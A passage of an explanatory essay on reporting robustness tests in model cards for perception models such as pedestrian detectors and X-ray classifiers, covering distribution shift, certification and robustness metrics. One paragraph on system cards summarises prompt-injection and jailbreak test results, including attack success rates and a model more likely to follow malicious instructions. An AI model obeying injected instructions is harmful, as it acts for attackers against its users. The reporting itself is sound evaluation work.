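# Reporting Robustness Tests in Model Cards: What Designers, Deployers and Regulators Can Learn from Them

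## Perception models, their failures, and who decides on their use

A perception model is a machine-learning model that turns sensor data into a statement about the world, such as "pedestrian here" for a camera image or "signs of pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Cars, drones and hospitals use such models, sometimes where a wrong answer can kill. Developers often publish a model with a model card, a short document that gives its intended use, test results and limits. Some researchers want the card to include robustness results as well, which show how well the model's performance holds up when its inputs are darker, blurrier or otherwise unlike the ones its developers worked with. Du, Legastelois and colleagues proposed one such set of tests in *Vision Checklist* (2022) and expected the results to help designers, deployers and the regulators involved in certification.

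### A pedestrian detector in an emergency brake

An automatic emergency brake warns the driver when a crash is imminent and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Congress has ordered the US government to require one on all new passenger vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is in charge of the resulting standard, which also covers braking for pedestrians, according to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

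A car's laser can detect an object in the way but cannot identify it. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. The car should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow a little for another moving vehicle, and it would be of little use if it stopped for every object. Telling pedestrians from vehicles takes a camera and, in their view, a learned model, because no other method can reliably identify a pedestrian from raw pixels.

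Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a complete brake of this kind and published its code and safety documents, so outsiders can follow every step. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Radar tracks objects ahead, and software calculates the time to collision. When that falls below four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian where the radar found the object. The network divides the image into a grid, proposes boxes for each cell that may contain an object, gives each box a class and a confidence score, and then discards duplicates. A separate check rejects images that do not resemble the training data. If a pedestrian detection remains after these steps, the car brakes at full power.

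The system can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for something that is not one, such as a traffic cone. Engineers call the second error ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rated the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, though an attentive driver can still avert it. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Their requirements therefore limit both errors. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and its false positives may not exceed 0.1% per image within 80 metres. Developers must trade one error against the other when they choose how high a confidence score has to be to count as a detection, because a lower threshold misses fewer pedestrians but causes more ghost braking.

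### Test data and distribution shift

Developers collect labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels, so nobody has to write a definition of a pedestrian into it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual practice of training on one part of the data, tuning the settings on another, and testing the finished model on the remaining images, which it has never processed. An advertised accuracy is usually the score on these test images.

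That score predicts performance in use well only if the held-out images resemble the ones the model will process there. Often they resemble the training images far more closely, because they come from the same cameras or hospital. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, developers of algorithms that read chest X-rays normally test them on a subset of the same population sample they trained them on, so poor performance elsewhere goes unnoticed.

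This problem is generally called distribution shift. Ferreira and colleagues define it as a change between training and use in the inputs, p(*x*), while the way labels arise from them, p(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Here *x* is an image and *y* its correct label. Fog, dusk or a faulty sensor can change how a scene looks but not its content. Winter coats pose a different problem for a detector trained in summer, because they change the content itself, although the people wearing them are still pedestrians. Many writers use the term more loosely, for any difference between the training data and the data in use. The looser sense is needed for hospitals, where the share of sick patients can change along with the machines.

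A change of light can be enough to disable a detector. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three person detectors of different designs on daylight drone photographs for search and rescue, then darkened the test images in software. With about 4.5% of the light left, which they liken to a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody on either of two datasets. Simulated rain reduced the number of people the same detectors found by at most 11% on one of those datasets. On 300 real night photographs, only 2 of 759 people were found. Vinaykumar and Kamasani are high-school students who worked with a single consumer graphics card, but they have released their code and results, and the effect is too large to depend on small details of method. The detectors also give no warning when they fail this way, so an operator looking at a frame without detections cannot tell whether the ground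 is empty or too dark for the detector.

Poor light can also cause false detections. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tests a system that uses a camera to confirm obstacles for an emergency brake. The system confirmed practically every real obstacle, both by day and in the evening. But about 77% of its confirmations were correct by day and only 27% in the evening, because street lighting and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the picture. The evening figure is based on only 92 samples. Still, someone who knew only that a system "gets worse in the dark" would not know whether to expect it to miss pedestrians or to brake for obstacles that aren't there.

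### A pneumonia classifier in a third hospital

A medical image classifier scores a whole image and need not draw boxes. Zech and colleagues trained networks to flag pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

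A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on held-out images from those two places and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Much of the gap seems to have arisen because the network used the hospital, rather than the lungs, to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The hospital strongly predicts the label, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. A model that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test. To check the explanation, the researchers assembled artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on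 its own test set. When they differed roughly tenfold, its internal score rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

The score of 0.931 was too high as an estimate of how well the network reads an X-ray, so the fall to 0.815 in Indiana does not seem to show that the network got worse there. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Its Indiana result was therefore no lower than its results at those two hospitals once it could no longer benefit from telling them apart. The Indiana figure is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. Moving between hospitals did lower some scores. A network trained only at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 there to 0.717 at NIH, although it did not do detectably worse in Indiana.

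Other models still perform well on outside data. In *External validation of a top-ranked model*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) tested the runner-up from a 2020 competition to detect pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the arteries of the lung) on CT scans of 1,038 patients in Dresden, and it scored 0.94. They also cite a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data and nearly 25% lost 0.1 or more, so scores usually decline, but most often by less than 0.1.

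Although the Dresden result was good overall, the model missed 45 of the 72 patients whose only clots lay in the smallest branches of the arteries. It missed none of the 136 with a clot in the main arteries. The competition had focused on larger clots.

### Operating conditions and certification

A performance figure therefore needs a statement of the conditions it applies to. A system's operating conditions, which engineers of automated vehicles call its "operational design domain", are the places, weather, light, equipment and users its makers designed it for. SMIRK's are deliberately limited to rural roads. The Dresden score comes from one-millimetre image slices of adults, taken with two scanner models from one manufacturer, so a hospital that scans children on other machines would learn little from it. Even within the stated conditions, no one can test everything. Ferreira and colleagues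 consider it impossible to validate a complete operational design domain because camera images can vary in too many ways.

Certification is a formal decision by an authority or officially accredited body that a product meets set requirements. Where the law requires certification, a maker may not sell the product without it. With a voluntary disclosure, the maker chooses what to test and publish, and nobody has to approve the result. The distinction is less clear in practice, since US carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards, but the regulator still sets the federal standards the vehicles must meet.

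Automatic emergency braking in the United States shows how much requirements can depend on who sets them. A voluntary pledge brought the brakes to market years before the federal deadline, but with much weaker performance requirements. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, and NHTSA brokered the pledge in 2016, and 20 carmakers agreed to fit the brakes to at least 95% of their vehicles. A pledge is more than a disclosure, but it is just as voluntary. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 have now kept it. A system qualified if it cut the vehicle's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, provided the maker also vouched for the timing of its warnings. The federal standard requires systems that can prevent crashes with other vehicles at up to 62 mph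 and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, but carmakers do not have to comply yet. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031.

### Three readers, three decisions

The designer, who builds a system around the model, must choose the model and its safeguards. In SMIRK the safeguards are the radar, the check for unfamiliar images and the restriction to country roads. A designer who knows that a detector produces false alarms under street lights can add a second sensor or raise the threshold, and one who knows that it detects nobody at dusk can switch it off then and tell the driver. Some failures arise from the rest of the vehicle. When IIHS (2026) tested cargo vans and heavy pickups, some detected a child-sized dummy at a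 distance and then lost it as they came closer. The institute suspects the cause is the combination of a short dummy, a tall front end and sensors mounted near the rearview mirror. A different model would not give those sensors a view over the hood.

The deployer, which may be a radiology department, a rescue service or a delivery company buying vans, uses the finished system and has to decide whether it suits a particular site. The IIHS results are already some help to the delivery company, because they show that certain vehicles did substantially worse at night on low beams than on high beams, which matters a good deal for evening rounds in town. A hospital can test the model on its own past scans, as the Dresden researchers did, if it has the scans, the labels and someone to do the work. Otherwise it has to rely on figures from other sites and judge how similar those sites are to its own.

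The regulator decides whether the product may be sold at all, including for use on roads and in hospitals that no official will ever inspect. Automatic emergency brakes show how difficult this decision can be. Almost all new light vehicles already have them, and NHTSA credits them with preventing many crashes. But in the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models, the brakes did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light, and it is now asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The perception model inside such a system makes the decision harder. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a learned model has no well-defined specification to check it against, that its predictions are difficult to trace, and that it can be wrong with high confidence.

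A robustness report in a model card would give designers, deployers and regulators the same few pages of results, from tests that the developer chose and ran. It might well help a designer compare two detectors, or help a deployer decide against using one at a particular site. It is much less obvious whether it can also help a regulator decide that a pedestrian detector or a diagnostic program is safe enough to sell.

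## What a model card contains and where robustness fits in it

By 2018, outsiders had found systematic errors in several commercial models, but only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation the developers supplied would hardly have helped a buyer find this out beforehand. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by Google researchers, therefore recommended that developers release every trained model with a model card, a record of one or two pages. The card was intended for companies choosing a model, policymakers and people affected by the model.

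### The nine sections

| Section | What the developer states there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and whom to contact |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | The groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change performance, and which of them the developer tested |
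| Metrics | The chosen performance measures and decision thresholds, the reasons for them, and the method of estimating uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any preprocessing |
| Training data | The same for the training data or, if they are confidential, at least how the relevant groups are distributed in them |
| Quantitative analyses | The results, for each factor alone and for factors in combination |
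| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms and measures against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data, and advice on further testing |

The list is a suggestion. Developers may adapt it, and Mitchell and colleagues do not ask companies to reveal proprietary training methods.

For a classifier, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends reporting four error rates and explaining which had priority during development. The two that matter most for an emergency brake are the false negative rate, which is the share of actual pedestrians that the detector misses, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of its detections that are wrong. The false discovery rate was 73% in the evening test of the radar-guided camera. The developer should also state the decision threshold, and an online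 card would ideally have a slider for changing it.

### Factors, breakdowns and difficult cases

Robustness appears mainly under "Factors", which Mitchell and colleagues divide into groups, instrumentation and environment. Groups are people who share one or more characteristics, such as age or skin type. Instrumentation is the equipment that captures the input. A face detector may perform differently, for example, with another lens or when a phone's portrait mode blurs the background. A hospital that buys its scanners from another manufacturer also changes the instrumentation. Environment is the setting in which the model runs. The paper's examples are poor light and humid air, which often make face detection less accurate. The drone detectors that found nobody at dusk failed because of an environmental factor.

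In this section, the developer lists the relevant factors, meaning those that could foreseeably change performance, and explains how it identified them. The developer also lists the factors it actually reports on, and should explain why if the two lists differ.

The results follow the same division. Mitchell and colleagues want results for combinations of factors as well as for each factor separately, because a detector could do acceptably at night and acceptably with children and still miss many children at night. Each further breakdown leaves fewer images per result, which is why they consider confidence intervals especially important here. If a detector misses 10% of 2,000 pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8.7% to 11.3%. If those pedestrians are spread evenly over four light levels and five cameras, each combination has only 100 of them, and the interval for a 10%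 miss rate widens to roughly 4% to 16%. Without the intervals, a reader could easily mistake a chance difference between two cameras for a real one.

Test data should include challenging cases as well as typical ones. For example, Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing a model meant for a workplace with a fairly uniform staff on one dataset that matches the staff and on another that includes people on whom it might perform worse, such as children and the elderly. Where no such data exist, synthetic data can sometimes take their place.

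A developer who did all this in 2018 could have published a respectable robustness report. The format did not prescribe one, though, and there was no agreed test it could have prescribed. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that show how a part performs under different test conditions. Machine learning, as Mitchell and colleagues put it, had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting their results. Their own standard procedure was the breakdown by groups of people. How dark to make the images and how many cameras to try was up to the developer. Two perfectly honest cards could therefore both give a figure for "low light" and still be impossible to compare, because one developer tested at half of normal daylight and the other at a twentieth. (The Vision Checklist and later proposals for evaluation cards try to close this gap.)

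### The smiling detector

One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a network that decides whether a person in a photo is smiling. The network was meant for uses such as finding smiling photos or describing pictures to blind people. Under "Factors", the card lists gender, age, race and skin type as relevant, along with camera and lens type, lighting and humidity. But it gives results only for gender and age because, according to the card, no public dataset of smiling faces had labels for the other factors. The training and test images both came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos.

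At the chosen threshold, all four error rates were between 4% and 14%. Among older men, however, a much larger share of the smiles the network detected were not smiles, and it missed more real smiles in men than in women.

This breakdown by group serves as a robustness report for some kinds of shift, such as a change in the mix of people. The overall miss rate is Σ *w*ᵍ*m*ᵍ, where *m*ᵍ is the share of smiles the network misses in group *g*, and *w*ᵍ is that group's share of all smiling faces. A deployer whose users are older than the celebrities can insert its own shares and get a better estimate than the published average. The calculation assumes that the miss rate within each group stays the same, so the users' photos must otherwise resemble those in CelebA.

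The card has the right headings but no results for a different camera, a different lens, dim light or humid air, which are the changes that matter most for a pedestrian detector. It still has some value, because a designer who wants to use the network in a dim bar can see that nobody reported a test in dim light, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

The lack of labels is also a weaker excuse than it looks. Anyone can darken the CelebA images in software, as the two students did with their drone photographs, and the smile labels will still be correct. Mitchell and colleagues recommend synthetic data for cases that would otherwise go untested. Measuring the effect of humidity or another lens does require new photos, though.

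The other example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is closer to a robustness report. It covers a model from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores online comments for "toxicity". Researchers built synthetic test sentences by inserting different identity terms into fixed templates, so that only the group mentioned changed. Version 1 did badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. This is in effect a perturbation test, since it makes a defined change to the input and measures the effect on the output. The card includes the caveat that the sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments.

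### The warning about integrity

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. They also thought cards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to become standardised enough to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not. A developer can mislead even with accurate figures, for instance by testing only in mild rain or by leaving out the one camera that performed poorly. They therefore present model cards as one tool among several, alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing and better ways for users to report problems.

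The paper assumes that a model card will accompany a model after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks, but it does not describe that review. A regulator who used the card to decide whether to allow the model at all would reverse this order.

The format has become looser since then. Google's *Model Cards* now says that no single format suits every model and recommends a flexible approach. Its introductory example is still a perception model, a dog breed classifier. The card for that model might cover partly hidden dogs, dogs very near or far away, and unusual camera angles. But the outline in Google's *Explore a model card* has only four parts (summary, usage and limitations, implementation, evaluation) and no separate section for factors. Google says some cards list conditions that reduce performance in the "limitations" section. Adversarial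 testing comes under the safety evaluations.

In another revision, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024) would replace "Ethical considerations" with two categories, one of which, "Trustworthiness", has an entry called "Reliable and Robust". They take the term from European, OECD and US guidelines, and summarize a robust model as one that performs as intended and minimizes unexpected harm when it operates in unintended ways. That is a reasonable aim, but it does not tell developers what to measure, so they could fill the entry with a sentence of reassurance instead of a table of results.

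### Datasheets, FactSheets and system cards

Several other documents are easy to confuse with model cards. They differ mainly in what they describe.

A datasheet for datasets describes data and contains no model results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, groups its questions under motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru also co-wrote the model card paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would require a datasheet for every training dataset before it enters an organisation's registry. A datasheet can still help a reader anticipate where a model might fail. If one had listed the pneumonia rate at each hospital in the X-ray study, a reader might have suspected that a network would learn to recognise the hospital.

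IBM's FactSheets, which appeared shortly before model cards, cover a whole AI service, which may contain several models. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, chose this level because a system built from safe components can still be unsafe, and good design can sometimes make a safe system from unsafe components. They based FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a written assurance that a product meets a standard. The supplier does its own testing, and the declaration is often voluntary, whereas certification, in their usage, is mandatory and requires third-party testing. In the United States, makers of children's products must have them tested by an accepted laboratory. They thought AI services might eventually need certification too, but probably only where the stakes are highest.

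The questions Arnold and colleagues ask suppliers about robustness are more explicit than those in the model card. Suppliers state what performance they expect on data with a different distribution and describe any tests. They also report whether they checked the service against adversarial attacks, which attacks they considered and what the results were. They may add results later but may not remove old ones. Arnold and colleagues knew of no standard way to test how sensitive a model is to a shift in the data. They also argued that suppliers should not be the ones to choose the metrics and test conditions, because they may choose conditions that make the service look good.

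A sample FactSheet for an invented fingerprint service shows what answers might look like. The service's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally frequent, is 3.7% on a public benchmark. For images from other types of sensors, the imaginary supplier predicts "extremely poor performance" but gives no figure. That warning could still give a lock manufacturer enough reason not to buy a scanner with a different type of sensor. The answer on attacks is less helpful, because the supplier names two kinds of attack and says the service "passed these tests" without giving the criteria for passing. The supplier describes its method of monitoring performance over time only as "proprietary", which the format allows as an answer.

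A machine-learning sensor combines, say, a camera and a model in one component and passes on only the result, such as "person present". Buyers of ordinary sensors get a datasheet, and *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022) argues that buyers of these sensors need one too, with measurements of how the surroundings affect the complete device's accuracy. In *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (2023), Stewart, Warden and colleagues built a person detector and wrote a datasheet for it. They tested three copies of the sensor with volunteers standing at three distances under three levels of light. The light made little difference, but performance fell sharply between three and five metres. The model's confidence was also about 20% lower for people with darker skin.

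This datasheet has the environmental results that the smiling detector's card lacks, but they cover less than they first appear to. The dimmest setting was about 208 lux, which is still a lit room, and the researchers suspect that the test room's high contrast helped. They list the sensor for outdoor use and for light of up to 10,000 lux, but they tested it indoors at no more than about 1,150. The group with the darkest skin made up 13% of the volunteers, or about five people. The document is also inconsistent about the number of participants, which is 38, 39 or 40 depending on the passage. The distances, which a designer would need when deciding where to mount the sensor, are 1, 3 and 5 metres in the main text but 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 metres in the appendix.

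Stewart and colleagues tested their sensor and a partner company's commercial sensor in the same room, but they could not compare the results directly because the company's sensor detected faces, theirs detected whole people, and the cameras differed. The company also obscured details of its data, model and training in its datasheet to protect its intellectual property. Like Mitchell and colleagues, Stewart and colleagues concede that such a document relies on the manufacturer's honesty, and they suggest certification by a trusted third party.

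The system cards of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are far longer and describe large general-purpose models, often together with the safeguards around them. In these cards, "robustness" mostly means resistance to attackers. The "Robustness" chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

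Such results can be detailed. VentureBeat reported figures from the 212-page card that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts at prompt injection succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted this kind of breakdown by conditions, although this one doesn't cover conditions that matter to a carmaker, such as fog.

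Instructions for use come with a finished product and are for the person operating it. A radiographer can learn from them which patients and scanners the software is for, and a driver can learn when the emergency brake may not work. The manufacturer writes these instructions, and may have bought the model from another company. A model card can supply some of the content, and the US Food and Drug Administration has drafted an example card for medical devices. But the manufacturer cannot simply copy the card's robustness figures if its camera, threshold or safeguards differ from those in the model developer's tests.

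## What robustness means and how it is measured

A robustness figure in a model card can be one of four things: an average over random corruptions, a result against the most damaging small change an attacker can find, a score on images from another place or group of people, or a proof that small changes don't change the model's answer. Each needs its own test, and a model that does well on one can do badly on another.

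In the formulas, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer, so P(*f*(*x*) = *y*) is ordinary accuracy. The letter *δ* stands for a change to the pixels and ‖*δ*‖ for its size.

| Sense | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness | average over *c* of P(*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*) | A corruption *c*, such as blur, which the tester applies without regard to the model |
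| Adversarial robustness | P(*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*) | The worst possible change for this model and this image, up to the limit *ε* |
| Robustness to natural shift | P(*f*(*x*) = *y*) on new data, or the lowest such value in any group *g* | The place, equipment, weather or people |
| Certified robustness | *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r*, with a proof | Any change up to the radius *r* |

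Researchers mostly measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 lets an attacker change every pixel, but by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps, which few people would notice.

### Average performance under corruption

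Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C. They used software to damage test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set.

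The tester runs the finished model on all 75 and records *E*(*s*, *c*), the share of wrong answers at severity *s* of corruption *c*. Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, written here as *E*ₐ:

CE(*c*) = [*E*(1, *c*) + … + *E*(5, *c*)] ÷ [*E*ₐ(1, *c*) + … + *E*ₐ(5, *c*)]

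The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scores 76.7, which means that it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of images wrong. The values behind ResNet-50's average range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

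The model must not have been trained on these corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an earlier finding that training on one kind of blur was not enough for a model to handle other kinds, so a model trained on all 15 corruptions might still fail on a new one. Newer test sets add more corruptions, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also uses two of these sets, one with 10 further corruptions and one with 12 that account for the scene's three-dimensional structure.

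Some researchers prefer to measure how much accuracy a model loses on corrupted inputs. Suppose model A errs on 5% of clean images and 20% of corrupted ones, and model B on 15% and 25%. A's error rate rises by 15 percentage points and B's by 10, so B is more robust if robustness means a small drop in accuracy. But A makes fewer errors on both kinds of image, so its overall error rate is lower whatever share of the images is corrupted.

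*YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) defines robustness as this difference, averaged over distortions. By that definition, a detector that found almost nothing in clean images would score well, because its performance could hardly drop. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report the drop, as a "relative" corruption error that subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, but they give it alongside the mCE. Their networks behaved like A and B. ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on both clean images (23.9% against 43.5%) and corrupted ones, but the relative figures suggested that robustness had declined from AlexNet to the ResNets. Both figures are correct, but a card that reported only the relative one would steer a buyer towards the worse network.

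Classifiers have improved a great deal since. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model with seven billion parameters that scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE to models that answer questions about pictures, using 49 corruptions and its own reference model. The best score is 62.9 on one set of questions and 85.0 on another, from different models. These two scores are not comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7 because the corruptions and the reference model are different.

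Object detectors need a different measure because they must find objects as well as name them. The usual one is mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the true box sufficiently. mAP combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, averaged over classes and over stricter and looser overlap requirements. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the mAP of four recent detectors fell steadily as corruption of the images in COCO, a standard detection dataset, grew more severe. In *VLOD-TTA* (2025), strong noise or pixelation reduced the mAP of YOLO-World, which detects whatever objects the user names in words, to nearly zero. mAP is too coarse for judging an emergency brake, though, because it mixes missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes across 80 classes.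 The designer would still need the miss rate and false alarm rate for pedestrians.

Cameras can also fail in ways that have little to do with weather or noise. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) adds 16 simulated camera and system faults to the usual corruptions and reports abrupt failures that those corruptions do not reproduce well. It also cites a 2023 benchmark that applies common corruptions to 3D detection, where a model locates objects in space from camera images or laser scans.

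### The worst case within a limit

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. Finding one takes a search, and the standard search uses the model's own gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual method:

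1. Choose a limit *ε* and start from the image or from a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the loss *L*, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient ∇*L* shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step *α* in that direction.
4. If the total change now exceeds *ε*, go back to the nearest permitted image.
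5. Repeat until the model errs or the steps run out.

In symbols, *x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + *α* · sgn(∇*L*)], where sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient and Π is the correction in step 4. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example.

That share is an upper bound, because a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed. Croce and Hein (2020) showed how loose the bound can be in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They combined four attacks into one package, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning, and retested more than 50 published models. Nearly all did worse than their developers had reported, and the robust accuracy of 13 fell by more than 10 percentage points. Some of the original tests had failed for trivial reasons. When a model is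 extremely confident, its gradient can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. In one such case, Croce and Hein divided the model's internal scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, and PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Readers can therefore learn very little from a card that reports robust accuracy without naming the attack.

AutoAttack is now commonly used to measure robustness. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under it and also invites attacks designed against a particular defence. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four of the stronger ImageNet classifiers, which were right 71% to 80% of the time on clean images and 42% to 62% of the time under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny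 images in ten classes, the best model on the leaderboard reaches about 75% with a limit of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 46% in 2017, against the attacks of that time.

Models that resist attack are less accurate on clean images, and developers seldom report the loss. Most such models are trained on adversarial examples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 attack-resistant models with ordinary ones, and the 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same design. For a pedestrian detector, this loss could easily outweigh the benefit, since nobody will have tampered with most of the images it processes. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) nevertheless recommends worst-case tests even where an attack is unlikely, because they may uncover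 weaknesses that random corruptions miss. That seems a better reason to run the tests than to choose a model by their results.

The limit *ε* also excludes the attacks that would be easiest to carry out on a road. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks that use printed patches, projected light and objects beside the road. Detectors that use laser scans are vulnerable to them, as are detectors that combine several cameras into a view from above. In one attack, a poster on the road surface made camera-based 3D detectors report an object that was not there. A poster changes a few pixels a great deal, so a robust accuracy of 62% against tiny changes across the whole image does not show how well a detector would resist one.

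### Natural shifts and the worst group

To test robustness to natural shift, the tester collects and labels new images from the condition of interest and measures the model's accuracy on them. This takes more work than running a blur filter, but the new images can differ in ways that no filter reproduces, as they did between the X-ray departments in New York and Indiana.

Several test sets measure robustness in ImageNet classification. DINOv3 correctly classifies 88.4% of the ordinary validation images, 81.4% of ImageNet-V2, an alternative set of test images, and 79.0% of ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set. Whether DINOv3 or PEcore, another large image model, is more robust depends on the test. PEcore does slightly better on ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs (89.0% against 86.9%), but worse on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C (22.7 against 19.6, where lower is better).

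Detectors with nearly the same score on an ordinary test can also differ under shift. Two of the detectors that *DINOv3* compares score 65.6 and 65.4 mAP on COCO. On COCO-O, which shows the same classes of object under six kinds of shift, they score 66.4 and 63.7. The first detector's higher score on COCO-O does not mean that it improved under shift, because the two sets contain different pictures. *DINOv3* therefore also reports "effective robustness", which is roughly how far a detector's COCO-O score exceeds the score expected from its COCO score.

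A model can do well on average over shifted images but hardly work for one group. To measure worst-group accuracy, the tester first divides the test set by features such as age, scanner or time of day, preferably before looking at any results, then calculates the accuracy in each group and reports the lowest. The model in the Dresden study, for example, had a good overall score but found only 37.5% of the patients whose clots were solely in the smallest arteries.

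Testers can only find the worst group among the groups they have labelled, which for the smiling detector were based only on age and gender. But the measure has an advantage over an average because nobody needs to know how common each group will be in use. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results for subsets partly for this reason.

### Proved stability

A certificate replaces the search for a damaging change with a proof that none exists within some radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method that researchers use most for large models:

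1. Choose a noise level *σ*.
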